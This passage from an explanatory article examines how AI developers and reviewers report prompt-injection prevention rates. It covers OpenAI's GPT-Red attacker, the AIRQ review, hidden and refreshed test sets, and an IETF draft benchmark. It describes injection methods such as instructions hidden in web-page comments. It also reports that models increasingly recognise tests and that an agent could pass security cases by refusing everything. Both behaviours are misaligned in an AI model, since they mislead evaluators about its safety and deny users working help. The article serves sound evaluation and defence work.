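The leaderboard ranks models and gives no prevention rate for any PromptArmor product. The conflict of interest would be much more serious if a company used its own benchmark to show that its defence worked, because it could tune the defence to the attacks or choose attacks that the defence already blocked. The result wouldn't mean much until an outside team supplied new attacks.

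### What "83% unverified" means

Buyers can also consult reviews that compare many products. The second-quarter 2026 edition of the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) scores 100 commercial and public agents on their exposure to attack, the damage they could do if hijacked, and their defences. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports AIRQ's finding that 83% of claimed defences lack independent verification.

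AIRQ gives agents credits for their defences, and 83% of those credits lack a mark for independent verification. This doesn't mean that 83% of the defences failed a test or that 83% of the agents are unsafe. The project's leader, Eugene Neelou, explains that "independent" here means evidence from public sources rather than a vendor's confidential documents. A filter that a good laboratory had tested in private would count as unverified, while a public document may describe a filter that nobody has seriously attacked. The 83% measures how little vendors publish and doesn't directly measure how many attacks they block.

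The 11% in the headline is the share of agents that combine high exposure with strong defences. It excludes agents with strong defences but low exposure, so the share of well-defended agents could be higher.

AIRQ's advice to buyers is still sound. The report recommends scoring each product twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer configures it, because the same platform can get quite different scores depending on the build. A prevention rate measured with every safeguard on doesn't apply to a customer who has switched one off.

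### Versions and tests that change

Even a model's name may not identify what the tester used. In August 2026, ChatGPT users received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, continued with the July version under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two by month, but a score quoted without the month could belong to either. Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a new version of Sol, came out on 17 November, less than six weeks after the October scores.

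Developers also retire tests. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the June 2026 system card gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.910 on attacks through function calls, which means the model failed about 9% of that test. In September, OpenAI dropped its function-calling test from its reports because recent models had "saturated" it, meaning that their scores were too close to perfect to be informative. Later models may well have improved enough in those ten weeks. A developer who retires a test should publish a final score on it so that readers can check.

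#### Public, hidden and refreshed attacks

Outsiders can find mistakes in a public test set, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did in AgentDojo, but developers can also train on it. Keeping the attacks hidden prevents this, but readers must then trust whoever holds them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the test environment, the checker and some sample attacks, and leave the other attacks with an organisation that doesn't sell defences, which can release old attacks when it replaces them.

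Replacing attacks keeps a test difficult, but the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Testers can make them comparable by rerunning at least one older model on the new set. They also need to check where the new attacks came from. OpenAI warns that earlier models do badly on its fixed jailbreak test partly because the attacks were designed to beat them. On one category of dangerous biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and Astra 98.2%. Some of that gap reflects the choice of attacks. An injection test built from attacks that had worked on last year's agent would have the same problem.

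Half of the prompts in the jailbreak test come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to produce training data. If a model does equally well on both halves, it has probably learned to resist more than the habits of one attacker. This split would also be valuable in tests of indirect injection.

A model can still recognise a hidden test as a test. 鲍 reports that OpenAI has noted its models are getting better at recognising tests, and that they sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. In 4.76% of simulated coding runs, OpenAI found signs in GPT-6 Sol's reasoning that it suspected a test, up from 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model is more suspicious in tests than in ordinary use, its measured prevention rate would be too high.

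### Publishing evidence without handing out attacks

A full log of every run would let outsiders check the scoring, count the techniques and recalculate the rate. It would also give working attacks to anyone who read it. Delaying publication until the developer has fixed its own model only partly solves this, because Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often work on other companies' models too.

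OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that real attackers can't use its capabilities, according to Help Net Security. That is a good reason not to release the model, but without it outsiders can't repeat the test behind the 97.13%. OpenAI could let a government institute or an independent laboratory run GPT-Red under supervision and publish its own account of the results.

Developers can disclose most of what a reader needs without helping anyone hijack an agent, including the number of scenarios, the attempt limit, the scoring rules and the margin of error. They can also publish logs that keep the tool calls and the verdict but replace the attack text with a label for the technique. Outsiders could use these logs to check for half-finished attacks and for scenarios that the agent never reached.

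Companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Anthropic's report of February 2026 separated results by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguard setting, whereas OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 did not separate them by type of agent, as VentureBeat noted. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's reports in general. Disclosing more can hurt the company, because a table with many conditions will usually contain at least one embarrassing number. Buyers who compare that number with a rival's single average will reward the company that disclosed less.

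### A draft standard

A common standard would make such comparisons fairer. In July 2026, four China Mobile employees proposed one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Their proposal, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), defines 55 measures in four groups, ranging from jailbreak resistance to log storage.

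The document has no official standing so far. It is a first draft, intended to be informational rather than a standard, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless the authors update it. No IETF working group appears to have adopted it, since its file name begins with an author's name instead of the "ietf" used for adopted drafts. The IETF says such drafts should be cited only as work in progress, so a vendor who claims to "meet the IETF benchmark" on the basis of this draft would be misleading its customers.

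Han and colleagues calculate every measure as the number of cases passed divided by the total. They count a case as failed if the agent doesn't respond in time, so an agent that freezes can't get a perfect security score. But an agent could still pass many of the security cases by promptly refusing to do anything. For indirect injection, they propose web pages with instructions hidden in comments or transparent text. Two pass rates calculated with this formula aren't comparable if the attacks and attempt limits differ.

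### A reporting form

The form below lists what a developer should publish with a prevention rate. The last column fills it in for OpenAI's 97.13%, using the September system card, which describes the test, and 鲍's report of the October scores. A cell is empty where neither source gives the information. Since OpenAI introduced the test with GPT-5.6, a buyer should also check that model's system card and the full October results before asking the company.

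| Item | What to state | GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The rate and how the tester calculated it | 97.13%, averaged per query |
| Model version | Name and date | GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 |
| Agent | Software, tools and system prompt | |
| Defence | What the test is meant to evaluate | Training against GPT-Red |
| Other safeguards | Which were on, and with what settings | |
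| Threat model | The attacker's goal and channel | Third-party content redirects the agent beyond the user's request |
| Attacker's access | What the attacker knows, sees and can change | |
| Attempt budget | Tries, queries or hours per scenario | |
| Source of attacks | Who or what wrote them, and when | GPT-Red |
| Size of the suite | Scenarios, attacks and distinct techniques | |
| Overlap with training | Which attacks, tasks or attackers were new to the defence | OpenAI also trains its models with GPT-Red; share of new attacks: |
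| Checker | What counts as success, and how often people agree with the verdict | |
| Baseline | The same agent and attacks without the defence | |
| False positives | Harmless items blocked, and what kind they were | |
| Utility | User tasks completed with and without attacks, compared with the undefended agent | |
| Uncertainty | A range that allows for repeated attempts in one scenario | |
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid, and whether others can repeat it | OpenAI |

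For this figure, the attempt budget and the number of scenarios matter most, because without them a reader can't tell whether GPT-Red failed in almost every scenario or eventually succeeded in almost every one. The next most important omission is a baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 96.23% helps a little as a comparison, but OpenAI had also trained that model against GPT-Red, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure what the training achieved.
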